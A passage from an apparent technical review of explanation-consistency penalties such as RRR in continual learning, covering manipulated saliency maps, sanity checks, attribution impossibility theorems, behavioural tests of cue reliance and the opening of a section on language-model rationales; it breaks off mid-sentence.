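The shift restores the warbler's original map, so RRR's penalty falls from 1.0 to zero. The network still relies on the leaves to tell a warbler from a finch, and it still misclassifies the warbler on the wire. Training could produce the second row unintentionally. The penalty pulls the warbler weights back to their old values, and the label loss can move the finch weights by the same amount because it depends only on the difference between the classes. Finches belong to the current task, so they have no reference maps to prevent this. Ebrahimi and colleagues do not report a test for such a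 shift, so it is unclear how often it happens.

One partial remedy is to explain the probability instead of the logit. Lerma and Lucas's companion paper, *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023), shows that the shift leaves the gradients of the probabilities unchanged. The reason is visible in the formula for that gradient:

$$\nabla_x p_c = p_c\Big(\nabla_x f_c - \sum_j p_j \nabla_x f_j\Big).$$

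The bracket subtracts a weighted average of all the logit gradients, so a term common to all of them cancels. But the gradients of the probability become very small when the network is confident. At a probability of 0.99, they are only about a hundredth of the typical difference between the logit gradients, so a penalty based on them would depend heavily on the network's confidence. Explaining the probability also wouldn't help with the watermark that replaced the plumage, because the feature itself changed in that case.

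### Networks retrained to give altered maps

Researchers have also trained networks to produce false maps. In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) continued training three ImageNet networks with a penalty that pushed Grad-CAM maps to highlight the border of the image, whatever the image showed. The table gives accuracy on the whole validation set and the share of maps from 10,000 validation images that met the researchers' threshold for success. The last two columns give the same share for two other explainers, which the penalty did not target.

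| | Accuracy before, per cent | Accuracy after, per cent | Altered: Grad-CAM | Altered: LRP | Altered: gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 72.4 | 71.5 | 89.2 | 5.8 | 0.0 |
| ResNet50 | 76.1 | 74.2 | 97.3 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| DenseNet121 | 74.4 | 73.7 | 81.8 | 0.4 | 92.1 |

In another experiment, Heo and colleagues used composite images containing both an elephant and a fire engine, and trained the networks to swap the maps for the two classes. With Grad-CAM, the swap worked for ResNet50 in 76.0 per cent of test images for one class and 87.5 per cent for the other, and the network's ImageNet accuracy fell by only 0.2 points. The swap almost never worked for DenseNet121.

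Heo and colleagues trained a DenseNet121 so that its Grad-CAM maps hid the most important regions, then checked whether the network had also stopped relying on those regions, which would make the new maps accurate. They disturbed parts of each image in order of importance and recorded how quickly the network's score fell. When they used the order from the original network's map, the score fell almost identically for the original and retrained networks. When they used the order from the retrained network's map, the score fell more slowly than with a random order. The retrained network therefore seems to have relied on much the same regions as before, although its map highlighted others.

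Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, trained networks to produce explanation maps resembling an arbitrary target, a picture of the number 42. They used MNIST and FashionMNIST, two collections of small greyscale images, and CIFAR-10. The altered maps had a structural similarity of about 0.8 to the target, where 1 means identical, and accuracy changed by only about 0.2 per cent. The effect held for test images the networks had not seen in training. A single retrained network also gave false maps under three different gradient-based explainers.

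Anders and colleagues use a theorem about the shape of image data to explain why this is possible. Real photographs occupy only a thin surface within the space of all possible pixel values, because most combinations of pixels look like noise. Training determines how the classifier's output changes along this surface but not how it changes in directions that leave it. A gradient map combines all the directions, and far more of them leave the surface than run along it, so the undetermined ones can dominate the map. If the surface has $d$ dimensions and the full space has $D$, then for any chosen target map there is a classifier that has the same outputs on all real data and a gradient map that differs from the target by a mean squared error of at most $d/D$, once both maps are suitably scaled.

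In the researchers' example, a bank scores loan applicants by gender and income. If tax is always 40 per cent of income, subtracting tax from 0.4 times income gives zero for every applicant. Adding a large multiple of this difference to the score changes no decision, but the explanation now shows income and tax as important and gender as minor.

As a remedy, Anders and colleagues also propose keeping only the part of the map that lies along the surface of real data, which made the maps considerably harder to manipulate. However, estimating that surface for CIFAR-10 took about 48 hours on four graphics cards, so repeating the estimate as new tasks arrived would require a lot of computation.

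An explanation map can also change when the network does not. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) changed only the image, so slightly that people could hardly see the difference. For six explanation methods, including LRP and plain gradients but not Grad-CAM, the altered image kept its classification, but its map closely matched that of an unrelated image. If a penalty uses one of these methods, matching the reference map on a stored photograph may therefore guarantee little about the map for a nearly identical photograph.

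### Why a trained-on explanation is weaker evidence

The loss that Anders and colleagues used has two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i \lVert g(x_i)-\tilde g(x_i)\rVert^2 + \gamma \sum_i \lVert h_{\tilde g}(x_i)-h^t\rVert^2.$$

The first term keeps the outputs of the new network $\tilde g$ close to those of the original network $g$, and the second brings the new network's map $h_{\tilde g}$ close to the target $h^t$. This has the same form as output distillation combined with an explanation-consistency penalty, but the target in RRR is the network's own earlier map instead of a picture of a number.

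A network can satisfy both loss terms even when the target map is unrelated to its reasons, so satisfying them with a genuine reference map doesn't prove that it has kept its old reasons. Training can reduce the penalty by restoring the old computation or by changing only the map.

An explanation-consistency penalty can make a stable map weaker evidence that a network's reasons are stable, as a calculation with made-up figures shows. Suppose that without the penalty, the map stays stable in 90 per cent of networks whose reasons are stable and in 20 per cent of networks whose reasons change. If stable and changed reasons start out equally likely, finding a stable map raises the probability of stable reasons from 50 to 82 per cent. If the penalty raises the two rates to 98 and 80 per cent, the same finding raises that probability only to 55 per cent.

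The penalty may still have made stable reasons more likely, but evidence for that has to come from something other than the map that training targeted. Maps for photographs outside the buffer are better evidence than maps for stored photographs, but they aren't conclusive, because the false maps in both retraining studies carried over to new images.

### Randomisation checks

Ebrahimi and colleagues support their choice of Grad-CAM and plain gradients by citing two tests from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018). One test replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working back towards the input. If the saliency map hardly changes, it can't depend much on what the network has learned. The other test trains a network on randomly shuffled labels, which it can only memorise, and compares its maps with those of a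 network trained on the true labels.

Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially in both tests. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values on the backward pass, gave almost the same maps even when all the weights were random. So did its combination with Grad-CAM. Adebayo and colleagues compare these maps to the output of an edge detector, which can pick out the shape of a bird without any training.

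A map that passes the weight test depends on the weights, but it may not identify the evidence behind the output. Heo and colleagues note that Grad-CAM passes these tests, yet a network could still be trained to make it give false maps. The tests also compare a working network with a ruined one, whereas in continual learning an explainer must detect much subtler differences between two working networks.

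Later researchers questioned the tests themselves. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP scored poorly on the weight test but clearly beat gradient methods at identifying the regions whose blurring most affected the output. They give two reasons for the conflict:

- **Noise scores well.** The test rewards maps that differ before and after randomisation, and two maps of pure noise differ almost completely. Gradient maps are noisy, so they may do well partly for that reason.
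- **Randomisation leaves part of the network intact.** If the early layers do not respond to a smooth lake surface, no later layer can use it, whether its weights are trained or random. A faithful map should then leave the lake blank both times. In a ResNet-34, connections that skip over layers preserved so much that the logits before and after randomising a layer were still clearly correlated.

The result of the weight test can also depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test on images built to contain more than one object, only one of which determined the label. Both plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation passed. Like the original study, *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reported that explainers that don't modify the gradients respond to randomisation, but it suggested that random weights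 may also make the gradients noisier.

Binder and colleagues object to using the tests to rank explainers, though they do not dispute that a good map should depend on the weights. If they are right, the tests support rejecting Guided Backpropagation for RRR less firmly than Ebrahimi and colleagues imply, and they would be a poor reason to prefer Grad-CAM to LRP.

### An impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on what explainers can reveal about a model if they are both complete and linear, as SHAP and integrated gradients are. An explainer is complete if its feature scores for an example add up to the difference between the model's output for that example and its average output over a set of baseline examples. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's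 score depends only on that feature's function.

Models that respond differently to a feature can give it the same attribution score. Suppose the only feature is the brightness of a watermark, which is 1 in the image and 0 in the baseline. Completeness requires its score to be $f(1)-f(0)$, where $f$ is the model's output. In the first model, the output rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the brightness does, and keeps rising beyond that. In the second, it rises from 0 to 1 by a brightness of 0.5 and then stays flat. In the third, it rises from 0 to 1.5 and then falls, passing 1 when the brightness is 1. The score is 1 in all three models, but making the watermark slightly brighter would raise the output in the first, leave it unchanged in the second and lower it in the third.

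The theorem makes this general under two conditions:

1. The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and at least some of the baseline lies outside the range of changes in question.
2. The family of possible models is rich enough to combine any local behaviour of interest with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size usually meet this condition.

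Suppose someone uses the feature's score to decide whether the output is sensitive to the watermark. Let sensitivity be the chance of correctly detecting this in the least favourable model that is sensitive to the watermark, and specificity the chance of correctly ruling it out in the least favourable model that is not. Then, for every possible decision rule,

$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1.$$

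Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, so no rule based on the scores can guarantee better results than guessing. In particular, a score of zero does not guarantee that the model ignores the watermark.

The same proof shows that, for any score and any local behaviour, some model in the family has both. A penalty that holds a feature's SHAP value at its old level therefore doesn't determine how the output responds to that feature. The limit also applies to drift measures based on these explainers, such as Cai and colleagues' SHAP value consistency.

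The theorem does not cover every explainer or every question. It applies to complete explainers, and Grad-CAM is not complete in general. Plain gradients still correctly show how the output responds to a sufficiently small change, and most explainers are accurate for linear models. The theorem also describes the worst case, so networks produced by real training could be easier to explain.

To test that possibility, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and compared the explanations with the effect of changing a feature. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing. Plain gradients sometimes did better on simple tables of data, but on images every explainer they tried was close to guessing. The features in the image tests were single pixels, and a single pixel seldom affects a classification much. The same explainers might or might not do better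 for whole regions, such as a bird or a patch of leaves, which these tests didn't cover.

### Equally accurate models with conflicting attributions

Even a perfectly faithful explanation applies to only one network, and training could have produced many others with the same accuracy. Researchers call this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The review *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) reports that models with nearly equal performance often have conflicting feature attributions.

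In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) tested which sources of randomness in training make explanations disagree. They trained pools of 100 networks that differed only in their starting weights, the order of the training data or the random switching-off of units during training. They compared attributions from four explainers, using only pairs of networks that gave the same prediction for the same input. The features with the highest attributions could differ even between networks with similar accuracy. On tabular data, different starting weights generally produced the least agreement, while on images the source of randomness mattered less.

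Apicella and colleagues caution that differing attributions do not prove that the networks' internal mechanisms differ. Some of the disagreement may come from the undetermined directions that Anders and colleagues describe, and some from differences in the evidence the networks use.

Real differences are especially likely when two features nearly always occur together, as plumage and leaves do in the warbler photographs. Networks can then weight the two features differently without losing accuracy. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that in such cases no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. If one good model relies more on plumage and another more on leaves, a faithful ranking must differ between them. Using the same ranking for both means either being wrong about one model or leaving the two features unordered. The researchers formalised the proof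 in Lean, a proof-checking language.

The reference map in RRR is therefore only one of many that training could have produced. With a different random start, RRR might have preserved a different division between plumage and leaves.

### How far these results apply to continual learning

A defender of explanation penalties can reply that hundreds of maps combined with a classification loss constrain a network far more than one map does. In the few-shot bird experiment, RRR ended with 500 stored photographs, whose maps contain 24,500 numbers in total. If birds appear in different places but the watermark is always in the corner, a feature that switches from detecting plumage to detecting the watermark will usually activate in the wrong cell, which raises the penalty.

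This makes some changes in a model's reasons harder to hide, but not impossible, because the millions of weights in a ResNet-18 could still produce the same 24,500 numbers in many ways. Heo and colleagues applied their penalty across the whole ImageNet training set, together with the ordinary classification loss, and the networks still learned to produce false maps.

The better reply is that ordinary continual learning doesn't reward false maps. The retrained networks gave misleading maps because researchers trained them to, whereas RRR's targets come from the network's earlier computation. The simplest way to match an old map may often be to keep the old features and weights, and the penalty's gradient had this effect in the first worked example of RRR.

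Gradient maps are usually well structured even though the classification loss allows almost any map. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest this may be because ordinary training also gives the logits some information about what typical images of each class look like. The maps became clearer when they trained networks to strengthen this information and worse when they weakened it. This supports the view that ordinary maps are not arbitrary, but it also suggests that a map for "warbler" may partly show what makes an image look like a typical warbler, which can differ from what the network uses to tell a warbler from a vireo.

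Unlike plain replay, RRR rewards the network for reproducing an old map even when the new task favours different evidence. The finch example shows how training could reproduce the map and fit the new task without restoring the old reasons. The retraining studies show that an explanation can be separated from the computation behind it, but not how often an ordinary explanation penalty causes this.

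A second explainer that played no part in training can partly check the first. In the border experiment by Heo and colleagues, LRP maps would have exposed the false Grad-CAM maps in all three networks, since at most 5.8 per cent of the LRP maps met the threshold. Gradient maps would have exposed them in two networks but not in DenseNet121. But when the researchers trained VGG19 to swap its LRP maps for elephants and fire engines, its Grad-CAM maps were also swapped in 96.5 per cent of cases.

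Two explainers that rely on similar calculations can fail together, so a second explainer used to check the first should work as differently from it as possible. Disagreement between the two is also hard to interpret, because explainers can rank the same networks differently for stability, as Elangovan and Ting found with chest X-rays.

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue that training for explanations is a good idea if the explanation is part of the computation. Their language model, Steerling-8B, calculates each logit as a sum of contributions from named concepts and a remainder. It is also trained with random words hidden, so that removing a word to measure its importance produces a kind of input the model was trained on.

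Under one definition, an explanation is faithful only if it predicts how much the output changes when someone alters the input or a concept, and only if training has prepared the model for such alterations. RRR's loss does not test, for example, whether covering the highlighted part of a warbler would lower the "warbler" score.

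## Tests of what the model relies on

A saliency map is indirect evidence of what a network relies on. A more direct test is to change one feature of the input and see whether the prediction changes. If a network labels a photograph of a bird among leaves "yellow warbler", but changes the label to "finch" when the leaves are replaced with a bare wire, then the leaves affected the prediction, even if the saliency map didn't highlight them.

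Such a test would have shown that the network in the earlier finch example relied on the leaves as much as before, even though the "warbler" map had moved off them. A change that leaves every prediction the same can't affect a test on predictions. But the test has to use the label or the lead over other classes, because the "warbler" score alone would have been as misleading as the map. When the leaves were taken away, that score would have fallen by 0.7 before the shift in weights and by 0.2 after it.

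### Ways to change a cue

Researchers can plant a decoy, a feature that matches the label in the training data but not in the test data. Because they made the cue themselves, they know where it is and how well it predicts the label. They can also keep the object and swap its background or colouring. Lee and colleagues did this with colour and summarised the result as a bias-flipped misclassification rate:

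$$\text{BMR} = \frac{\big|\{i : h(x_i)=y_i,\; h(x_i^*)\neq y_i\}\big|}{\big|\{i : h(x_i)=y_i\}\big|}.$$

Here $h(x_i)$ is the network's answer for image $x_i$, $y_i$ is the right answer, and $x_i^*$ is the same image with only the cue changed. If the network classifies 80 images correctly and 20 of those answers become wrong after the change, the rate is 25 per cent. Some cues, such as the sex of a person in a photograph, are hard to edit. For those, Lee and colleagues compared accuracy between groups, which is weaker evidence because the groups can differ in other ways.

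A third kind of test deletes part of the input, for instance by covering the bird with a grey patch. The patch is unfamiliar to the network, so a change in the output may be due to the patch rather than the loss of the bird. Deletion can also miss a cue when another cue can replace it. If a network labels an image "warbler" whenever it contains yellow plumage or leaves, removing only one of them from an image with both doesn't change the answer. The test has to remove both to show that the network uses them.

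These tests cover only the cues that someone thought to change, and they don't show how the network processes them. But they measure a cue's effect on the answer without relying on an explainer.

### When a person marks the wrong evidence

*Right for the Right Reasons* contains some of the clearest evidence that a penalty on explanations can change what a network relies on. Ross and colleagues trained small networks, with two hidden layers of 50 and 30 units, to minimise

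$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log \hat y_{nk} + \lambda_1 \sum_{n,d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k \log \hat y_{nk}\Big)^2 + \lambda_2\sum_i \theta_i^2 .$$

The first term is the ordinary classification loss, where $\hat y_{nk}$ is the predicted probability of class $k$ for example $n$ and $y_{nk}$ is 1 for the correct class. The last term keeps the weights small. In the middle term, $A_{nd}$ is 1 if a person has marked feature $d$ of example $n$ as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. This penalty grows when a small change in an irrelevant feature would change the predicted probabilities. Because the penalty uses log probabilities, adding the same function to every logit doesn't affect it. It therefore avoids the weakness that the finch example shows in RRR.

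Decoy MNIST adds a small grey square to a random corner of each handwritten digit. In the training images, the square's shade was $255 - 25y$ for digit $y$, so a 3 had a shade of 180 and a 7 had a shade of 80. In the test images, the shade was random. On ordinary digits, the network scored 98 per cent in training and 96 per cent on the test. With the squares, it scored 99.6 per cent in training but only 55 per cent on the test. It had still learned something about the digits' shapes, since guessing would give about 10 per cent. Marking the squares as irrelevant restored test accuracy to the level for ordinary digits.

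The Iris-Cancer experiment tested a model's reliance on some of its inputs by removing them. Each example combined 30 measurements of a tumour with four measurements of an iris flower, and both sets predicted the label. Average test accuracy fell from 92 to 81 per cent when the researchers removed the flower measurements from the test data. When they had marked those measurements as irrelevant during training, removing them barely changed accuracy.

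Both results come from changes in behaviour, so they don't depend on whether the gradient is a faithful explanation. They also show how much the outcome depends on the marks. In a third experiment, the label of a five-by-five image followed from either of two rules, one about its corners and one about the middle of its top row. Unpenalised networks always learned the corner rule. Marking the corners as irrelevant made networks switch to the top-row rule, although over a wide range of settings they used a mixture of both. The switch required marking about 5 per cent of the training images, or 50 images if every training batch included some marked ones.

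The strength of such a penalty is hard to choose because the usual validation data contain the same misleading cue, so a network that relies on the grey square will do well on them. Ross and colleagues recommend increasing $\lambda_1$ until the penalty is about as large as the classification loss. If the penalty is much larger, the network ignores the labels and does no better than guessing.

They also tried a method that needs no human annotation. They trained one network, marked the features where its gradients were largest, and trained another with a penalty on those features. On Decoy MNIST, one repetition was enough to recover ordinary accuracy, but after several more the networks partly returned to relying on the grey squares. Penalising the old explanation helps when the first network has learned the squares. RRR instead penalises a network for leaving its old evidence, which would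 presumably do harm in that case.

### Guided explanations on unfamiliar data

Later work has applied the same idea to larger models, with mixed results. In language tasks, people mark the words that justify a label, and training penalises the model when its explanation highlights other words. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, tested whether this makes a classifier rely on the marked words. They trained a language model to judge the sentiment of sentences from film reviews and tested it on other collections of reviews, using 15 random seeds for each condition.

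One version applied the penalty to attention in the top layer. Another applied it to attention rollout, which combines attention across all layers, and required the penalty to stay close to the lowest value it could reach. The table shows how well three explainers picked out the marked words in the original kind of data, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The last two columns show the F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, on two unfamiliar datasets.

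| | Top-layer attention | Attention rollout | DecompX | F1: film reviews | F1: Amazon reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation penalty | 35.6 | 27.9 | 57.5 | 91.0 | 83.9 |
| Penalty on top-layer attention | 78.6 | 27.9 | 57.8 | 93.1 | 84.1 |
| Strict penalty on attention rollout | 63.2 | 89.1 | 81.3 | 89.6 | 81.4 |

Applying the penalty to top-layer attention more than doubled that explainer's agreement with people. Agreement hardly changed for DecompX, which traces contributions through the whole model and was not used in training. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the model satisfied the penalty in its top layer while lower layers continued to rely on other words. Classification improved slightly on unfamiliar reviews, mainly because fewer runs did badly. The gain on the film reviews was 2.1 points, but the standard deviation across runs was 4.4 points without the penalty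 and 2.4 with it.

The strict penalty on attention rollout increased all three explainers' agreement with the marked words, so it probably changed what the model relied on. But accuracy fell, including on the original kind of data. Across runs, agreement with the marked words did not predict accuracy on unfamiliar reviews. The study covers one model and one task, and its evidence about reliance comes from comparing explainers. Deleting or replacing the marked words would test reliance more directly.

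Human marks may also be less useful to a model than they seem. Researchers often rate them by sufficiency, which is how well a model can predict the label from the marked words alone. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) compared sufficiency with the effect of training a model's attention on the marks, and found that highly informative marks were not likely to help the model classify the text correctly.

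Results in vision are more favourable. *Divisive Decisions* (2025) examines classifiers trained to match the image regions that people consider important. This guidance improved generalisation to unfamiliar test data on two tasks, detecting computer-generated faces and detecting attempts to fool an iris scanner. Guiding the difference between the maps for the two possible answers helped further in difficult cases. Using the difference may have another advantage, because a term common to both logits cancels out as long as neither map has had its negative values removed.

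The choice of explainer can matter as much as the guidance. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) combines guided explanations with training on images altered to mislead the network. Replacing Grad-CAM with SmoothGrad raised accuracy on three unfamiliar image collections: from 38.2 to 40.5 per cent on LabelMe, from 39.0 to 44.5 on SUN09 and from 46.6 to 50.2 on VOC2007. But in the original RRR experiment on birds, Grad-CAM did better than SmoothGrad, so an explainer that works well in one training method may work poorly in another.

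### Spurious cues in a sequence of tasks

Elisha and colleagues provide the most direct published evidence about RRR and spurious cues. They trained ResNet-18 networks on two image collections. Fitzpatrick17K has 16,577 photographs of 114 skin conditions. About 47 per cent show the two lightest of six skin types and 13 per cent the two darkest, so a network may learn to use skin tone as a cue to the condition. The other, ImageNet-100C, has ten tasks of ten classes each. They added visual noise to a large or small share of one class's photographs, depending on the level of bias, and to 1 per cent of those in the other classes.

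The table compares RRR with Saha and Roy's patch-storing method, two debiasing methods (BiasPruner and BGS) and C3L, which directs relevance to visual attributes chosen in advance. BiasPruner is designed for continual learning on medical images. Lee and colleagues' BGS stores an equal number of old images for each combination of class and cue, then retrains the network's last layer on them.

| Final accuracy, per cent | Fitzpatrick17K | ImageNet-100C |
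|---|---|---|
| RRR | 38.69 | 31.49 |
| Saha and Roy's method | 40.58 | 32.97 |
| BGS | 56.85 | 51.39 |
| BiasPruner | 58.13 | 48.52 |
| C3L | 60.47 | 64.19 |

RRR did worst on both, about 18 points behind BGS on Fitzpatrick17K and 20 points behind on ImageNet-100C. This fits the argument that a penalty on changed maps preserves bad evidence along with good. But Elisha and colleagues report no result for plain replay, so RRR may have increased reliance on the cues, reduced it slightly or had no effect. The debiasing methods also have an advantage because they are built for this problem. BGS, for example, requires information about which stored images contain the cue.

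Final accuracy is also a crude measure of reliance, because it falls when a network forgets old classes or learns new ones poorly. On ImageNet-100C, RRR trails the other debiasing methods by 17 to 20 points and C3L by almost 33, which looks like too much for the noise alone to explain. If the test photographs are clean and the noise marks one class in each task, a network that recognised those ten classes only by their noise would get all their photographs wrong, which would lower accuracy by 10 points. If the noise marks a single class in the whole sequence, accuracy would fall by only 1 point. Unless many test photographs also contain noise, the rest of each gap must have another cause.

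A better measure for ImageNet-100C would be how each answer changes when noise is added or removed. For Fitzpatrick17K, researchers could report accuracy separately for each skin type. Lee and colleagues show that measuring changes in answers can detect a real improvement. On ten tasks from CIFAR-100 with colour as the cue, 29.2 per cent of correct answers changed with the colouring when the model was trained using replay with 1,000 stored images. Adding BGS lowered that share to 20.9 per cent and raised accuracy from 54.8 to 59.4 per cent.

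### Unfamiliar photographs after fine-tuning

Elisha and colleagues also tested whether explanation-based training helps a network classify photographs unlike those it learned from. They fine-tuned networks already trained on ImageNet on 2,500 of its photographs, five from each of 500 classes. They then measured accuracy on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, used here as sets of difficult test photographs.

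| Accuracy, per cent | Before fine-tuning | After, with RRR | After, with C3L |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 on ImageNet-A | 8.59 | 7.92 | 20.15 |
| ResNet-18 on ObjectNet | 21.88 | 21.56 | 36.93 |
| Vision transformer on ImageNet-A | 13.48 | 13.18 | 30.82 |
| Vision transformer on ObjectNet | 33.92 | 34.49 | 58.04 |

RRR changed accuracy by less than 1 point in every case, while C3L raised it by 12 to 24 points. The C3L result is good evidence that its networks learned features that carry over to unfamiliar photographs. It doesn't show what those features are or whether they are the attributes C3L was meant to strengthen. C3L also had more information than RRR, including attribute lists from a language model and 20,000 photographs (40 per class) for filtering those lists.

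The RRR result is harder to interpret. RRR is meant to keep a network relying on the same evidence as before, so accuracy might well stay the same even if the method worked perfectly. Ordinary fine-tuning on so few photographs could have lowered accuracy, in which case RRR would have protected the network, but Elisha and colleagues did not include this comparison. The experiment also has only one stage of training, so it provides little information about how reasons drift over a sequence of tasks.

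The figures show that RRR did not improve the evidence these networks relied on at the start. A practitioner whose network already relies on poor cues should not expect the penalty to correct this.

### Changes in attribution and changes in behaviour

If a changed explanation reliably came with changed behaviour, maps would be a cheap substitute for intervention. Hemmat and Fatemi (2025), in *Delta-Audit*, measured this relation between two versions of a model, A and B. They scored each feature by removing it, which here meant replacing it with a typical value from the training data:

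$$\phi_j(x) = f(x) - f(x_{-j}), \qquad \Delta\phi_j(x) = \phi_j^B(x) - \phi_j^A(x).$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's score for a chosen class, and $x_{-j}$ is the input without feature $j$. For each pair of versions, the total change in attribution was correlated with the size of the change in output across test inputs.

A comparison of 45 pairs of models covered five model types and three small datasets. The average correlation was 0.81 for random forests, 0.44 for support vector machines, 0.42 for nearest-neighbour classifiers, 0.39 for logistic regression and 0.17 for gradient-boosted trees. Individual pairs varied widely. The correlation was 0.998 when a support vector machine for diagnosing breast cancer switched to a different kind of similarity function, but −0.04 for one pair of gradient-boosted models.

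Part of this relation is built into the calculation. Substituting the first formula into the second gives

$$\Delta\phi_j(x) = \Delta f(x) - \Delta f(x_{-j}),$$

so the change in output is part of every feature's change in attribution. If an update changed the scores of the original inputs but not those of the inputs with a feature removed, the correlation would be exactly 1. Even with this built-in link, the average over the five types of model is only about 0.45.

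The correlation also can't resolve the warbler problem, in which the output stays the same but the evidence changes. Such cases would lower the correlation. Hemmat and Fatemi suggest treating an update as risky if the attributions change considerably but the correlation is below 0.2. This is reasonable with their explainer because it computes each attribution by intervening. A large change in attribution with a steady output then shows that the model depends on some feature more or less than before. The same change in a Grad-CAM map could come from the explainer. None of the 45 pairs involved a deep network or a model that kept learning, so the figures may not apply to continual learning.

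*Reasoning Stabilization Point*, the study of fine-tuned text classifiers, comes closer to that setting because it follows the same model through training and plants a known shortcut. Its only behavioural evidence is a modest loss of accuracy on texts without markers. Dhayalkar does not report a correlation between the marker's share of attribution and its effect on the answers, so it is unknown how strongly the two are related.

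Testing a model on texts without markers may also miss much of its reliance on markers. One in five training texts had no marker, so a model could learn to read the text only when there was no marker to follow. Wrong markers would reveal this. If adding a negative marker to a positive review changed the model's prediction to "negative", the marker had overridden the text. Dhayalkar did not run this test, which needs no further training.

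### The missing experiment

None of these studies plants a known cue, trains a network on a sequence of tasks with and without RRR's penalty, and measures both how stable the network's saliency maps are and how much it relies on the cue. Such an experiment could use ten bird classes from ImageNet, with new photographs of the same species in each of five tasks. Because the species would stay the same, a later task could change the evidence for a class the network already knows.

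1. **Plant the cue.** Put a small coloured patch in every photograph. In one version of the experiment, the colour matches the species in 90 per cent of first-task photographs and is random afterwards. In the other, it is random in the first task and matches the species in later ones.
2. **Vary its position.** Put the patch in a corner in some runs and on the bird in others. A coarse Grad-CAM map could show evidence moving to the corner, but it would probably miss a switch from plumage to a patch in the same cell.
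3. **Train the networks.** Compare plain replay, RRR and DER++, with the same stored photographs and computing time. Include the control proposed earlier, a penalty on late feature maps combined with fixed random weights. Also include a penalty in which people mark the patch as irrelevant, as in *Right for the Right Reasons*. If that doesn't reduce reliance on the patch, something is wrong with the penalty or the measurement. Train at least ten networks for each condition.
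4. **Measure the maps.** After each task, compare the maps of photographs outside the buffer with the maps from just after the first task. Use Grad-CAM and an explainer that played no part in training, such as one based on covering regions.
5. **Measure reliance.** Show the network each of those photographs with a patch that matches the species, a patch that matches another species, a patch in a colour it has never seen and no patch at all.

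Reliance on the cue is then

$$R = P(\text{correct}\mid\text{matching patch}) - P(\text{correct}\mid\text{conflicting patch}).$$

If a network is right 90 per cent of the time with a matching patch and 60 per cent with a conflicting one, $R$ is 30 points. The unfamiliar colour controls for the effect of editing the picture, which was a problem in Lee and colleagues' tests with watermarks on ImageNet photographs. Adding a watermark changed about as many answers whether or not the network had learned the class associated with it, apparently because the network reassigned many of the edited images to the newest classes. A network that is barely right about a photograph may change its answer after almost any edit.

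RRR should have opposite effects in the two versions. When the cue comes first, the stored maps will often highlight the patch, so RRR should keep $R$ higher than plain replay does. When the cue comes later, the stored maps should highlight the bird, so RRR should keep $R$ lower. Lee and colleagues found a pattern like the first with other methods, where a colour bias from the first of ten CIFAR-100 tasks was still measurable after nine unbiased ones. Adding RRR to their experiment would be a quick way to measure its effect on reliance, but a saliency map couldn't show whether the network was using colour, because colour covers the whole picture.

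The version in which the cue comes later is the better test of RRR's main claim. If $R$ stays low under RRR but rises under plain replay and the random-weight penalty, preserving explanations has helped preserve the model's reasons. If the random-weight penalty works equally well, stable features are enough to keep $R$ low. If $R$ rises while the maps stay on the bird, the penalty has preserved the explanations even though the model's reasons have changed. Counts of how often each outcome occurs, with and without the penalty, would replace the made-up figures in the earlier calculation of how much a stable map reveals about stable reasons.

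## Written reasons in language models

A language model can write out its reasons, so an explanation-consistency penalty for it needs no separate explainer. The reference explanation could be a rationale, which is a written reason for an answer, or a reasoning trace (also called a chain of thought), which is the step-by-step text that many models produce before they answer. Training the model to reproduce that text could serve as the penalty.

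### From saliency maps to text

Let $x$ be an old question and $r$ its stored rationale, a sequence of tokens $r_1, r_2, \dots$. The penalty is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(r_t \mid x, r_1,\dots,r_{t-1}).$$

The penalty falls as the current model gives a higher probability to each stored token, given the question and the tokens before it. These probabilities are ordinary outputs, so training needs no second derivatives. The penalty is closer to output distillation than to RRR because it constrains what the model writes, while a Grad-CAM penalty constrains a quantity computed from the features and weights behind the answer.

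Another option is to have the updated model write a new rationale and measure its distance from the old one. Gradients can't pass through the discrete step of choosing a token, so this distance could only serve as a reward in reinforcement learning or as a measure of drift. A useful distance has to reflect differences in meaning, which takes a person or another language model to judge. Counting shared words would not work well, since "because of the plumage, not the leaves" and "because of the leaves, not the plumage" contain the same words but give opposite reasons.

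### Replaying rationales

Xiong, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Rationale-Enhanced Language Models are Better Continual Relation Learners*, come close to RRR in form, because their replay buffer holds a written reason alongside each example. Their task is to identify how two named things in a sentence are related, for example that one film is "followed by" another. New relations arrive over ten tasks. For every training sentence, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the correct relation and asked it to explain why it was correct. They then trained T5, a smaller language model, with the loss

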